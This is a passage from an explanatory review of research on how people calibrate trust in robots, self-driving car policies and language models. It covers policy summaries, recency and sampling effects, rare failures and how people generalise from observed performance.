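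The evidence against the random-states group's judgements is stronger for particular situations. Two of the seven critical test scenes were simple scenes that only the better policy could handle. Anyone who trusted both policies equally in those two scenes was wrong about at least one policy. Like Ana, the group may have been right on average without knowing where the worse policy would fail.

But the main result also doesn't show that the critical-states group knew where the policy would fail, because it combines the answers to all seven scenes. Someone who took over from the worse policy in every scene would add at least as much to the difference as someone who took over only where it was needed. The researchers report that this group was consistently more inclined to take over from the worse policy. That could mean general distrust, like that of Ben, the passenger who drove the whole way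 himself.

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, designed an experiment that separates the two. They gave a simulated car a good policy in three of a highway's four lanes. In the leftmost lane the car could only speed up or, in another version, only slow down, so the researchers knew where a person should take over. They showed 160 people a policy summary of five driving episodes, then ten pairs of paused scenes, and asked in which scene of each pair they would take control. They scored only the five pairs that had a right answer.

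Everyone saw the flawed policy, but the summaries differed in quality. The researchers scored each candidate summary by training a simple program on it and measuring how well the program predicted the car's actions in other episodes. People who saw a high-scoring summary chose the right moment to take over more often than people who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02), and they were more likely to identify the left lane as the problem. So the choice of episodes can change where people intervene, as well as how much they trust a policy overall. No group saw random episodes, so the experiment cannot show whether a high-scoring summary works better than a random sample.

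### More trust in both policies

Across the seven critical scenes, people who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy, including the worse one, than people who had seen random states or the rollout. The overall effect of exposure was significant (p = 0.006).

Participants saw the cars cope with tense-looking moments, and this seems to have reassured them. The better policy's critical states all looked reasonable, and the flaws that the researchers name in the worse policy's states are false alarms and easy scenes rather than crashes. A sample made up entirely of critical states should make a policy look worse than it is only if the sample includes the policy's failures.

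The extra trust may well have been warranted for the better policy. If a policy will do the right thing in a scene, taking over gains nothing, and the other groups were probably too quick to do it. For the worse policy, whether the trust was warranted must vary from scene to scene. In the two scenes where it was known to fail, any reluctance to take over is overtrust, and a supervisor who has watched ten reassuring clips could be in more danger than one who has watched none. Huang and colleagues see the two effects together as good news, because people trusted the policies more overall and distinguished between them better. To find out whether that trust was warranted, researchers would have to compare each person's answer in each scene with what the policy then did there and with what the person would have done at the wheel.

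As in the Pong experiment, participants lost nothing by taking over needlessly or by crashing. People may behave differently when they are late for a train or have a child in the car.

### When the policy's own values are wrong

The method has a more basic weakness, because it uses the policy's own Q-values to find critical states. Suppose a car has never learned that trains are dangerous. At a crossing with a train coming, its Q-values for braking, holding speed and speeding up might be 88, 90 and 86, the same as on an empty road. The best action beats the mean by only 2, so the crossing falls far below the top 10% of states and the viewer never sees it. The sample is therefore most likely to omit the worst kind of error, a danger that is missing from the policy's Q-values. The viewer could then detect the error only by noticing that such crossings were not shown, and the Pong experiment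 suggests that people are poor at noticing what is missing.

Even with correct values, the rule can miss dangerous states because it compares the best action with the average one. Huang and colleagues divided the car's steering into 200 actions. If 199 of them are worth 100 and one that steers the car into a barrier is worth −1,000, the mean is still 94.5, so the state hardly counts as critical. Missing the state does no harm unless the policy chooses the disastrous action, which the viewer would very much want to know about.

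One remedy is to have human experts, rather than the policy, determine which states are critical. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) proposes learning these states from experts to guide automated searches for failures in autonomous systems. An expert would flag the railway crossing whatever the car's Q-values were. But experts have to imagine or observe the relevant situations, and they may not know what confuses a neural network. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also relies heavily on human knowledge, since viewers must recognise when a critical state is missing or out of place. They leave open how to interpret a policy that performs well but has critical states that make no sense, though they suspect it will fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

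A state can also be missing because the policy never reached it during recording. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects viewers in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, the closest study to a replication of the driving experiment. They trained a program to reach a goal in a simple grid of four connected rooms. It usually succeeded from the room where it had trained and usually failed from another. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, each watched ten recordings. One group saw random recordings, and another saw recordings containing the states of lowest entropy. Both sets started in the training room. For the third group, a separate program had first steered the agent to places all over the grid.

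Everyone then saw the agent start in the room where it did badly and chose which of three continuations was real. The random-states group was right 4% of the time, the critical-states group 15% and the group with varied starting points 36%. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The first two groups had not seen the agent in that part of the grid, and one of the false continuations showed it succeeding. They probably chose that one, since Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

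Each group had only ten people, but 4% is so far below chance that the recordings must have misled people about that room. Showing critical states did little to prevent this, because the program could pick them only from places the agent had already been. On another task, 57 people predicted whether an agent would succeed from a new starting point, and their accuracy was similar for all three kinds of recording, between 63% and 69%. Varied recordings therefore helped on one of the two tasks, and people still did hardly better than guessing on that one.

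### Larger and more physical tests

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports the largest of the later experiments, which tested whether people could tell if an agent had got better or worse. The 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a board and tried to avoid lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system offered a new policy, which the researchers had warned could be worse than the old one. Three groups watched the two policies side by side before accepting or rejecting the new one. The first group saw them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group got only a notice that the agent had changed.

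The board people saw greatly affected how well they judged an update. When an update had made the agent worse on average over 18 boards, people who saw the most revealing board judged it correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board were correct 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. An update can fix the mistakes someone has just corrected while making the agent worse elsewhere, and the familiar board shows only the improvement. People who saw the familiar board were good at judging play on that board. When an update had improved play there, they recognised it in 89.8% of cases, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the most revealing board.

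The revealing board also did better than a random one (p < 0.0001), although that comparison, like the one in the driving experiment, counts several judgements by the same person as separate observations. At the end, each participant chose once whether to let the agent play for a cash bonus or to play themselves. People who had seen revealing boards let the agent play more often than those who had seen random ones (p = 0.02 on a one-sided test), but the differences from the other two groups were not significant. Among people who had seen revealing boards, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who did not, which is stronger evidence of calibration. The researchers found no such difference in the other groups.

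These results support the claim that random states can leave people unable to compare two policies, and they come from several times as many participants as the driving experiment had. They don't show whether critical states are the right solution, because Solomon and colleagues chose their boards differently. Their method requires scoring both policies on every board to find the one where they differ most. A developer with those scores could simply tell the user which policy is better, so the method is more useful for explaining a difference than for discovering one.

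Few tests of this kind have been published, and almost all take place on a screen. Qian and Unhelkar (2024), in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, observe that most research on policy summaries has used simulated robots. They brought 24 people into a laboratory to learn how a robot sorted blocks into two bins. Everyone could request animated examples, and half could also set up scenes for the real robot. The participants then predicted the robot's behaviour in situations nobody had programmed it for, such as objects in unexpected places or changed lighting. Those who had used the real robot were right 81% of the time, and the others 75%. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

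Qian and Unhelkar measured people's predictions rather than their trust. Narayan (2025) did the same in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, with simulated robots on a grid. Sheidlower and colleagues had people watch a real robot arm repeatedly try to put cans on a shelf, but they studied what information people want. None of these researchers compared people's trust in a physical robot after critical states with their trust after random ones. Qian and Unhelkar also found out which states people choose when they can set up their own. One participant replaced the green blocks with green markers and a pack of gum to see whether the robot would pick them up, and another put a shoe on the table.

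## Which observations weigh most, and do people allow for what they have not seen?

Two people can watch a robot in the same states, see it succeed at the same rate, and still trust it to different degrees. If the policy doesn't change, the order of the episodes carries no information, so an ideal observer would give a failure in the first minute the same weight as one in the last. She would also consider why she saw these states and not others. Real people remember some episodes better than others, and they may never consider how the states they saw were selected.

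### The last thing people see

*Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2024) tested how the order of successes and failures affects ratings of a robot, using six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The arm delivered all the parts in two videos, some in two, and none in two. Each of 53 people saw the videos in one of three orders, with the failures at the start, in the middle or at the end. After each video, they rated how competently the robot had done that job. They then played a short memory game, which separated the videos from the final questions, and rated the robot as a whole.

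People who saw the robot's failures last gave it lower ratings afterward. They rated its competence at 2.01 on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.93 among people who saw the failures first and 2.88 among those who saw them in the middle. Their trust was also lower, at 2.59 compared with 3.68 and 3.65. But the ratings people gave between videos averaged about the same in all three groups, so the groups broadly agreed about the robot's performance while they were watching it.

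Psychologists call giving extra weight to the latest items a *recency effect*, and a simple rule for updating impressions produces one. Suppose a viewer scores a success as 7, a partial success as 4 and a failure as 1. Her overall impression starts at 4 and moves a third of the way towards each video's score. The last video then makes up 33% of her final impression and the first only 4%. She ends at 2.7 if the failures come last, 4.4 if they come in the middle and 5.3 if they come first.

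The participants behaved only partly like this viewer. Those who saw the failures first did not end up with a better impression than those who saw them in the middle. A good ending didn't raise either group's opinion, as they rated the whole session 3.44 and 3.56, close to their averages of 3.46 and 3.73 for the separate videos. Only the group that saw the failures last rated the session very differently, giving it 2.18 after averaging 3.61 for the separate videos. Luebbers and colleagues cite a study of imaginary hotel stays that found a similar asymmetry, in which bad events affected satisfaction most when they came late and good events when they came early. But with about 18 people in each order, the robot experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from a good ending.

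Lower trust after a bad ending can be sensible. The participants could not rule out that the robot was getting worse, for instance because its gripper was wearing out. That possibility would justify their lower forecasts of its future performance, but not their lower ratings of how it had done over the whole session.

Luebbers and colleagues recommend that researchers collect ratings throughout an experiment and average them, since the averages did not depend on order. This works because each rating concerned a single video, and six numbers have the same average in any order. People's overall trust may still change while they watch. In work by Desai and others that Luebbers and colleagues describe, people reported their current trust at intervals. Their trust fell steeply when the robot became less reliable and recovered slowly once the robot did well again.

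The questions between the videos may have contributed to the recency effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) summarises experiments by Hogarth and Einhorn in which people who evaluated each item as it arrived gave most weight to the latest ones, while people who were free to wait until the end mostly gave more weight to the earliest. In another study that Luebbers and colleagues cite, people who watched an ultimate Frisbee player and gave a single verdict at the end also put most weight on the skills they saw first. A passenger isn't asked to rate her car after every junction, so her first few days with it may matter more than the results from the robot videos would imply.

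Luebbers and colleagues propose that robots could exploit the effect by scheduling riskier jobs away from the end of a session, or by showing likely failures more prominently to someone who relies on the robot too much. This might bring a person's average trust closer to the robot's average reliability. It would not improve resolution, because the person would learn nothing new about which jobs the robot fails at.

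### Some failures count more than others

The kind of failure may matter as well as its timing. Violette and colleagues had people bet on either a robot or a coin, and compared five ways the robot could fail to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Some versions ended with the failure, and in others the robot then succeeded. About 30 people saw each version. The researchers combined each bet with the person's stated confidence into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot), then measured how far the score moved after the first video.

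| What the robot did first | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it (a slip) | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds (a lapse) | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a thermos flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

People who saw the robot succeed at the first attempt moved by +1.31. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 0.9, so the order of neighbouring figures in the table could easily be different. A test across the five failures gave p = 0.034, which rose to 0.068 when the researchers corrected for running three tests. The 3.6-point difference between the slip and the thermos is about three times its standard error, but it is the largest of ten possible comparisons, and the largest of ten will often look large by chance.

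The ranking, if real, has little to do with how much damage each failure did. The slip leaves the bottle on the table, where the robot can try again, but after the thermos mistake somebody has lost a flask. Part of the leniency toward the thermos mistake must come from the 42% of its viewers who took it for a success, because people won't lower their trust over a failure they don't recognise. Violette and colleagues also suggest that viewers gave the robot partial credit for doing half of the job. After the robot picked up a stapler by mistake, one participant thought it had moved the stapler well and believed in its abilities, but was unsure that it would pick the right item next time.

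Other viewers misread the cause. When asked whether the robot had had difficulty physically moving the bottle, 29% of participants gave an answer that didn't match the video they had seen, mostly by saying yes after another kind of failure. Such a mistake can misdirect people's trust without changing how much they trust the robot. Someone who blames a weak grip will watch the robot closely when it lifts something heavy, but should be watching when it chooses between two similar objects.

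The effect of errors may also depend on the type of robot. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (2026), every participant saw both correct and faulty behaviour, and errors reduced trust, enjoyment and satisfaction. The drop was larger for a robot that handles objects than for one that drives around. The researchers could only speculate about why. The two robots also did different tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the robot from that of the task.

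### How much can two successes repair?

Violette and colleagues then showed everyone two more videos of the robot succeeding and asked them to choose between robot and coin again, with no money at stake. Of all 326 participants, including those who had never seen the robot fail, 95% chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Those whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower than the rest (3.88 against 4.58), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, but they were now more confident in the robot than before they had seen it do anything.

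Three attempts are very little to go on. Take someone who starts with no idea of the robot's success rate and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. By the standard formula, she should expect it to succeed next time with probability

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2).

That gives 60% after one failure and two successes, and 80% after three successes. The robot is the better bet in both cases, so nearly everyone chose correctly. High confidence is harder to justify, because after one failure and two successes there is still a 31% chance that the robot's true success rate is below the coin's. To rule out any success rate below 90% at the usual 95% confidence, she would need to see something like 45 successes in 46 attempts.

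Viewers may have had reasons to expect more, such as a general belief that robot arms work. We can't tell from the experiment whether they trusted the robot too much, because there was no policy to compare their trust with. A person operated the arm by remote control in every video, which the viewers did not know.

The order of events also favoured the robot. Everyone who saw a failure saw it before the successes, so nobody saw two successes and then a failure. In the experiment by Luebbers and colleagues, a failure followed by successes did not affect how competent people remembered the robot to be. Violette and colleagues warn that trust is unlikely to stay high if the robot keeps failing.

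When the robot failed and then succeeded within one video, viewers' bets were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had seen it succeed on the first try. This leniency makes sense when the robot is putting a bottle in a bin, since the owner mainly wants the bottle in the bin and can wait a few seconds. A car that misses the signal at a railway crossing may not get a second attempt, so a passenger would be wrong to judge it as leniently.

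### One odd episode in a good record

Longer contact lets researchers see how people treat a single lapse by a robot that otherwise does well. *Judging Robot Ability* (Surdel, Bigman and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 2,660 people played a competitive game against a robot. The researchers measured explicit impressions, which people report on a rating scale, and implicit impressions, which researchers infer, for instance from how a glimpse of the robot's picture affects someone's judgement of an unrelated image. Rare, out-of-character behaviour affected only explicit impressions, and implicit ones shifted only when such behaviour was moderately common.

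*When Robots are Surprising* reports nine further studies with 3,735 people and finds the same split for industrial robots, surgical robots and self-driving cars. It traces part of the difference to how diagnostic the odd behaviour is, meaning how much it reveals about competence. A strong reaction to one blunder can therefore be rational. Suppose a good player blunders in 1% of games and a poor one in 30%. One blunder multiplies the odds that the player is poor by 30, while nine games without one divide those odds by only about 23. After ten games with one blunder, an observer who started out undecided should lean slightly towards "poor".

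The same reasoning supports people's sharp reaction to a single wrong move in the Pong experiment, provided that a good policy would almost never make that move. But not every failure is so informative. Even an excellent robot arm sometimes drops a wet glass, so people learn little about how good an arm is from seeing that happen.

Surdel and colleagues also found that people who had formed a strong first impression gave too much weight to evidence of competence when they revised their explicit ratings. This fits the quick recovery in the betting experiment, but fits less well with the lasting harm done by a bad ending in the parts-fetching videos. No experiment has yet varied the order, the number of failures and the strength of the first impression together. It is also unclear whether explicit or implicit impressions govern behaviour. This is conjecture, but if quick reactions depend on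 the implicit impression, a passenger could report less trust after a scare and still be slow to look up at the next crossing.

### Failures that are too rare to feel real

In all these studies, viewers saw at least one failure or the robot's full range of behavior. But a robot's most serious failures may be so rare that a viewer sees none of them. Psychologists have studied this problem with gambles, in research on *decisions from experience*, where people learn the odds by trying the gamble instead of reading them.

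In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons and could sample outcomes by pressing each as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

One of the pairs resembles the passenger's problem. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Similarly, paying attention throughout a journey is a small, certain loss, while reading a book carries a small chance of a very large one. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned from the buttons. People tend to choose as if rare events mattered less than their probability warrants when they learn from experience, and more when they read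 the odds.

Much of this comes from looking too briefly. The students typically pressed the buttons 15 times in all before deciding, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability. In the choice just described, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Small samples have this effect even when nothing biases them. Suppose a car makes an error on 2% of trips and each passenger takes 15 trips. About 74% of passengers will see no errors, and the other 26% will see an error rate of about 7% or more, which is over three times the true rate. Averaged over all passengers, the observed rate is still 2%. A survey that reported only average trust could therefore find it perfectly calibrated even if no individual passenger's trust was.

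Researchers have disagreed about whether any psychological effect remains once sampling error is removed. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006, as Barron and Ursino (2013) explain in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, that the students had simply not seen the rare outcomes often enough. The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues, which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, partly supports both sides. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between reading about the odds and experiencing them, and in 36% of trials people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But some difference remained in trials where the frequencies people had seen nearly matched the true odds.

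The effect was about 20 percentage points when one option was certain and the other risky, but on one of the two measures it almost disappeared when both were risky. A passenger who compares a self-driving car with her own imperfect driving is choosing between two risky options, so she may underweight rare failures less than the students did. The participants were also playing for small sums, with no fear of injury. The experiments establish a tendency and some of its causes, but they don't show how much a passenger will overtrust a car.

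Hertwig and colleagues also found a recency effect. When they split each student's samples into an earlier and a later half, the later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half only 59%. This effect reduces the influence of rare outcomes, which are unlikely to be among the most recent samples. Wulff and colleagues pooled later experiments and found recency only when people chose when to stop sampling, not when the experimenter fixed the number of samples. People may stop once a run of outcomes convinces them, so the latest outcomes would match their choice even if they had not forgotten the earlier ones.

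A smooth start may also lead people to stop observing early. In two studies that Wulff and colleagues list, people who had seen outcomes vary took more samples than people who had seen the same outcome every time (16 versus 11 in one study, 15 versus 3 in the other). A passenger whose car has behaved perfectly for a week may likewise stop watching it and read a book, and she will then miss some evidence that could have changed her mind.

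### Why a bad start can last

In the button experiments, a bad outcome had no consequences until the final choice, so people could keep sampling after one. Robot owners usually bear the consequences of each outcome. If the robot breaks a plate, its owner may stop using it and so learn nothing more about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one. They use the effect to explain why people and organisations can look averse to risk and change even if they have no such trait.

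Denrell (2020) explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner who pursues options that seem good and avoids those that seem bad will correct overestimates but not underestimates. This happens because people keep observing the options they pursue and stop observing the ones they avoid. For example, 100 households might each have a robot that loads the dishwasher correctly 80% of the time. Each household tries it twice and takes the share of successes as its estimate. Households that saw two successes keep using the robot for a year, and the others stop using it.

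| First two attempts | Households | Estimate after two attempts | Estimate after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 64 | 100% | about 80% |
| One success | 32 | 50% | 50% |
| No successes | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all households | 100 | 80% | about 67% |

After two attempts, every household trusts the robot too much or too little, but the errors cancel out and average trust equals the robot's reliability. A year later, the 64 households that trusted it too much have seen it fail about one time in five and have lowered their trust to match. The 36 that trusted it too little have seen nothing new, so their trust has not changed. Average trust has therefore fallen by 13 points, although the robot is just as reliable and no household has miscalculated.

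The effect can occur even when people don't give up entirely. Denrell extends the theory to learners who sample less of whatever they think is worse. Suppose the 36 disappointed households use the robot five times over the year, while the satisfied ones use it 50 times. The disappointed households' estimates rise to 71% and 57% on average, and the average for all households is about 77%, which is closer to the truth but still too low.

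The same thing can happen with one kind of state. A driver who has had a scare at a railway crossing may take the wheel at every crossing from then on, while letting the car drive itself elsewhere. Her trust in the car at crossings will then stop changing, even as her trust on ordinary roads keeps adjusting, because she no longer sees how it handles crossings. If the manufacturer fixes the fault in an update, she won't learn of it from her own drives, though given the stakes she may be wise to keep taking over anyway.

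This also limits what we can learn about recovery from the betting experiment. People who bet on the coin after seeing a slip still had to watch the next two videos, in which the robot succeeded. In a home or a factory, some of them would have stopped watching. The paper-mill operators Lee and See describe, who rejected their automated controllers, may have been in this position, since an operator can't see what a controller does well while it is switched off.

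Undertrust outlasts overtrust only if people who keep using a robot see it fail. They soon will if it fails one time in five. But if a car makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 trips, a passenger who takes two trips a day would need 137 years to expect to see one, and it would probably kill her. The hot stove effect is therefore a good reason to expect lasting undertrust of clumsy household robots, but overtrust is likely to last longer with machines that fail rarely and badly.

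### Do people ask where their sample came from?

A household that has put its robot away could in principle correct for what it missed by reasoning, "We have seen only two attempts, and we stopped because they went badly." People seem to remember enough to make such corrections. Wulff and colleagues report that participants in gambling experiments remembered fairly well how often they had seen each outcome, at least when researchers pooled their answers. The difficulty is in using an accurate memory of the sample to judge what lies outside it.

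Fiedler (2000), in *Beware of samples!*, argues that people are bad at allowing for what they have not seen. The samples they judge from, whether from the world or from their own memory, are often skewed because some things are closer, more striking or more in the focus of attention than others. He argues that people lack the *metacognitive* ability, the capacity to examine their own thinking, to notice this skew and correct for it, so it carries over into their judgements.

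Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell (2023), in *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making*, add that biased data alone can distort a judgement, even when memory and reasoning are unbiased. For example, a teacher's assessment of a pupil can be no better than the evidence the teacher happens to have.

One form of skew on Fiedler's list is selection by outcome. A viewer might see ten clips in which a car drives correctly. If someone drew the clips at random, a policy that fails in half of all clips would have had about one chance in 1,000 of producing them, so she can practically rule that policy out. If someone picked the clips because the car drove correctly, that policy could have supplied them as easily as a perfect one, so they are no evidence against it. The footage is identical in both cases, so she needs to know how the clips were selected to judge what they show about the policy.

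Choosing recordings by outcome can also mislead an investigator about how often a robot fails in particular conditions. Suppose a car makes 1,000 trips, 100 of them in rain, and goes wrong on ten of the rainy trips and ten of the dry ones. An investigator watches recordings of all 20 failures and, for comparison, 20 successful trips chosen at random. Her sample includes all ten rainy failures but only about two rainy successes, so the car fails on roughly 85% of the rainy trips she watches, although its true failure rate in rain is 10%. Weighting the recordings by how often it rains would not correct this, because her sample overstates the failure rate among rainy trips. To correct it, she would have to know how many successful trips she had left out.

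Research on inductive reasoning, which studies how people generalise from examples, provides some good evidence against Fiedler's pessimism. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) showed people identical examples of things with an unfamiliar property and varied only the explanation of how the examples had been selected. Some participants were told that the examples had been chosen because they belonged to one category, and others because they had the property. In all four experiments, the second group was less willing to extend the property to other categories.

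The second group had more reason to be cautious. Suppose a biologist shows us 20 animals with a certain enzyme, all of them small birds. If she tested only small birds, we learn nothing from the absence of large ones. If she searched all birds for the enzyme and found no large ones with it, that suggests large birds lack it. The participants made a similar distinction, treating missing examples as evidence when the selection method made them so.

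Young children can do something similar. In *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum taught children and adults new words for unfamiliar objects. Both groups applied a word only to very similar objects when a knowledgeable teacher had picked the examples, but applied it more widely when they had picked the examples themselves. A teacher who wanted to convey a broad meaning would probably have chosen more varied examples, whereas the learner's own choices are not evidence of the word's meaning.

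These results fit a contradiction that Schulze and Hertwig (2021) describe in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*. Babies appear to be surprisingly capable intuitive statisticians, while studies of adults have often found their statistical reasoning poor. The paper relates this contradiction to the difference between learning from experience and learning from a description. If that is right, poor performance on written probability problems is weak evidence that people can't learn sensibly from watching a robot.

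Applied to robots, the research on selection suggests that a viewer's trust could depend on what she is told about how the clips were chosen, as well as on the clips themselves. Suppose she watches videos of a self-driving car, and none of them includes a railway crossing. If a neighbour filmed them on his way to work, she should stay uncertain about how the car handles crossings. If an engineer searched the car's whole record for situations it handles well, she should suspect that it handles crossings badly. People who reason like Hayes and colleagues' participants would distinguish between these cases. But viewers in the Pong experiment, who were told how their examples had been selected, did not significantly lower their trust when a critical state was missing.

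The experiments on reasoning also don't show that people adjust by the right amount, or that they would ask how the examples were selected if nobody mentioned it. Participants got a clear and truthful account of where the examples came from, which a passenger rarely gets. Much of what she sees also depends on choices she doesn't think of as sampling, such as which road she takes to work and when she looks up from her book.

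## How do people extend what they have seen to new tasks and situations?

A passenger who has never seen her self-driving car at a railway crossing still has expectations of how it will behave there, which she forms by extending what she has seen. Two people can extend the same observations differently. Suppose a household robot has loaded the dishwasher ten times without breaking anything, and its owner wonders whether to let it wash her wine glasses by hand. She will be confident if she thinks both jobs come down to gentle handling, but she will learn little from the ten loads if she considers washing by hand a separate skill. Which view serves her better depends on whether the robot's skill at one job carries over to the other. One policy may use the same careful grip for everything, while another may have trained on plates and never handled a wine glass.

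An observer who has seen a large and fair sample of a robot's work on one job can still misjudge how it will do on others, if the way she generalizes doesn't fit the robot. People have a lifetime of practice at judging other people, whose skills tend to go together in familiar ways, but a machine's skills may go together differently.

### Measuring the rule

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this rule for large language models, which are programs that answer questions in text. Language models are easier to study than robots in this respect, because a test takes seconds and the right answer is known. The paper defines the *human generalization function* as

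b(x | x′, f),

the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′. For a robot, f would be the policy, and x and x′ would be states or tasks.

The researchers collected 18,972 judgements through an online survey. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. One test consists of exam questions in subjects from law to chemistry, and the other consists of puzzles chosen because models found them hard. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate or kept it.

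In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimate of how a model would do on one question after seeing its answer to the other. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, doesn't usually change people's view of its arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, the researchers trained a program during the survey to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed those pairs more often. The collected judgements therefore describe how people generalise when they do, but greatly overstate how often people generalise.

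People's revisions followed a pattern that a program could learn. The researchers gave BERT, a small language model from 2018, the text of both questions and the result of the first. Given one pair of questions that had changed most people's minds and one that had not, BERT would correctly identify the pair that had 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was correct would do so 60% of the time, and adding whether both questions came from the same task would raise that to 69%. So people were using something about the content of the questions besides which task they came from.

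Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones. For randomly paired questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their view after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. People were unlikely to change their view of whether a model could handle hard chemistry if it correctly answered a simple question about colour, but more likely to if it got the colour question wrong. One participant explained their change of view by saying that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

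Judging someone's ability at one task from their performance on another works better for people than for a machine for which different tasks are easy. A person who can't name the colour of grass probably can't balance a chemical equation either. Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2, an open model released in 2023. It calculated a quantity in economics correctly, then failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle, but failed to do so in another with almost the same wording. In each case, people who had seen the first answer became more confident that the second would be correct.

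A smaller survey in the same paper compared the two kinds of judgement directly. Participants saw answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, some from language models and some from people, without knowing which were which. When they confidently predicted that the next answer would be right or wrong, their prediction was correct more often if the answer came from a person. The human answers came from only 15 people and covered two subjects, but the result fits the idea that people judge machines by a rule they learned from dealing with other people.

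People may also use a cruder rule when they have less information. Many viewers in the grid experiment by Frost and colleagues assumed that an agent that did well in one room would do well in all of them. Rooms in a grid look much alike, whereas a sitcom question and a sum don't. The risk of misplaced trust seems greatest when two situations look similar to a person but differ for the policy. For example, a railway crossing may look to a driver like another junction with a stop line.

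### When people choose the tasks

The earlier formula for average reliability took the deployment distribution as given. But a robot's owner decides which jobs to give it, and she decides partly on the basis of trust. Vafa and colleagues therefore write performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x), summed over all questions,

where t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if not, and h(x | f) is the share of its work that question x makes up once people have formed a view of the model. A better model has more questions with t(x) = 1, but it may also tempt people to use it where it fails.

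The paper illustrates this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of these three kinds. She sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it just those 100 questions, and it gets them all right. She concludes that the second can do all mathematics, so she gives it all 300, and it gets 100 wrong. The second model ends up with a 33% error rate even though it can do everything the first can and more.

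With the better model, she gets 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is unlikely in a quiz, but it would be true of medical advice or of a robot lifting a patient out of bed.

Vafa and colleagues proved that such reversals are possible for any pair of models in which one can do everything the other can, as long as the better one makes some mistakes and the worse one gets something right. The proof lets people choose questions in any way at all, including giving the better model only the questions it gets wrong. To find out whether real people's beliefs cause the problem, the researchers scored eight language models, using BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing one answer. The score for a single question is

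b if the model answers correctly, and α × (1 − b) if it does not,

averaged over 500 pairs of questions and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α gives more weight to errors. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her belief is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. These are the scores of three of the models, from weakest to strongest:

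| Model | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, and the reverse was true of Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The scores only weakly support that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, a score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. All eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, so whichever model people were judging, they gave it a little over a 60% chance of answering these questions correctly. A gap of 0.013 on 500 pairs could well be chance. The score also doesn't measure mistakes that a cautious user would suffer, because someone who insists on 99% would not use a model she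 believes to be right 60% of the time.

The formula also penalises good models even when people's beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 40%, and people give each model exactly that chance of being right on every question. At the 99% threshold, the better model scores 0.22 and the worse one 0.60, because people are less prepared for an error from a system that is usually right. A second score in the paper, based on how surprised people would be by each result, also puts GPT-4 last at 99%, but it penalises good models in the same way.

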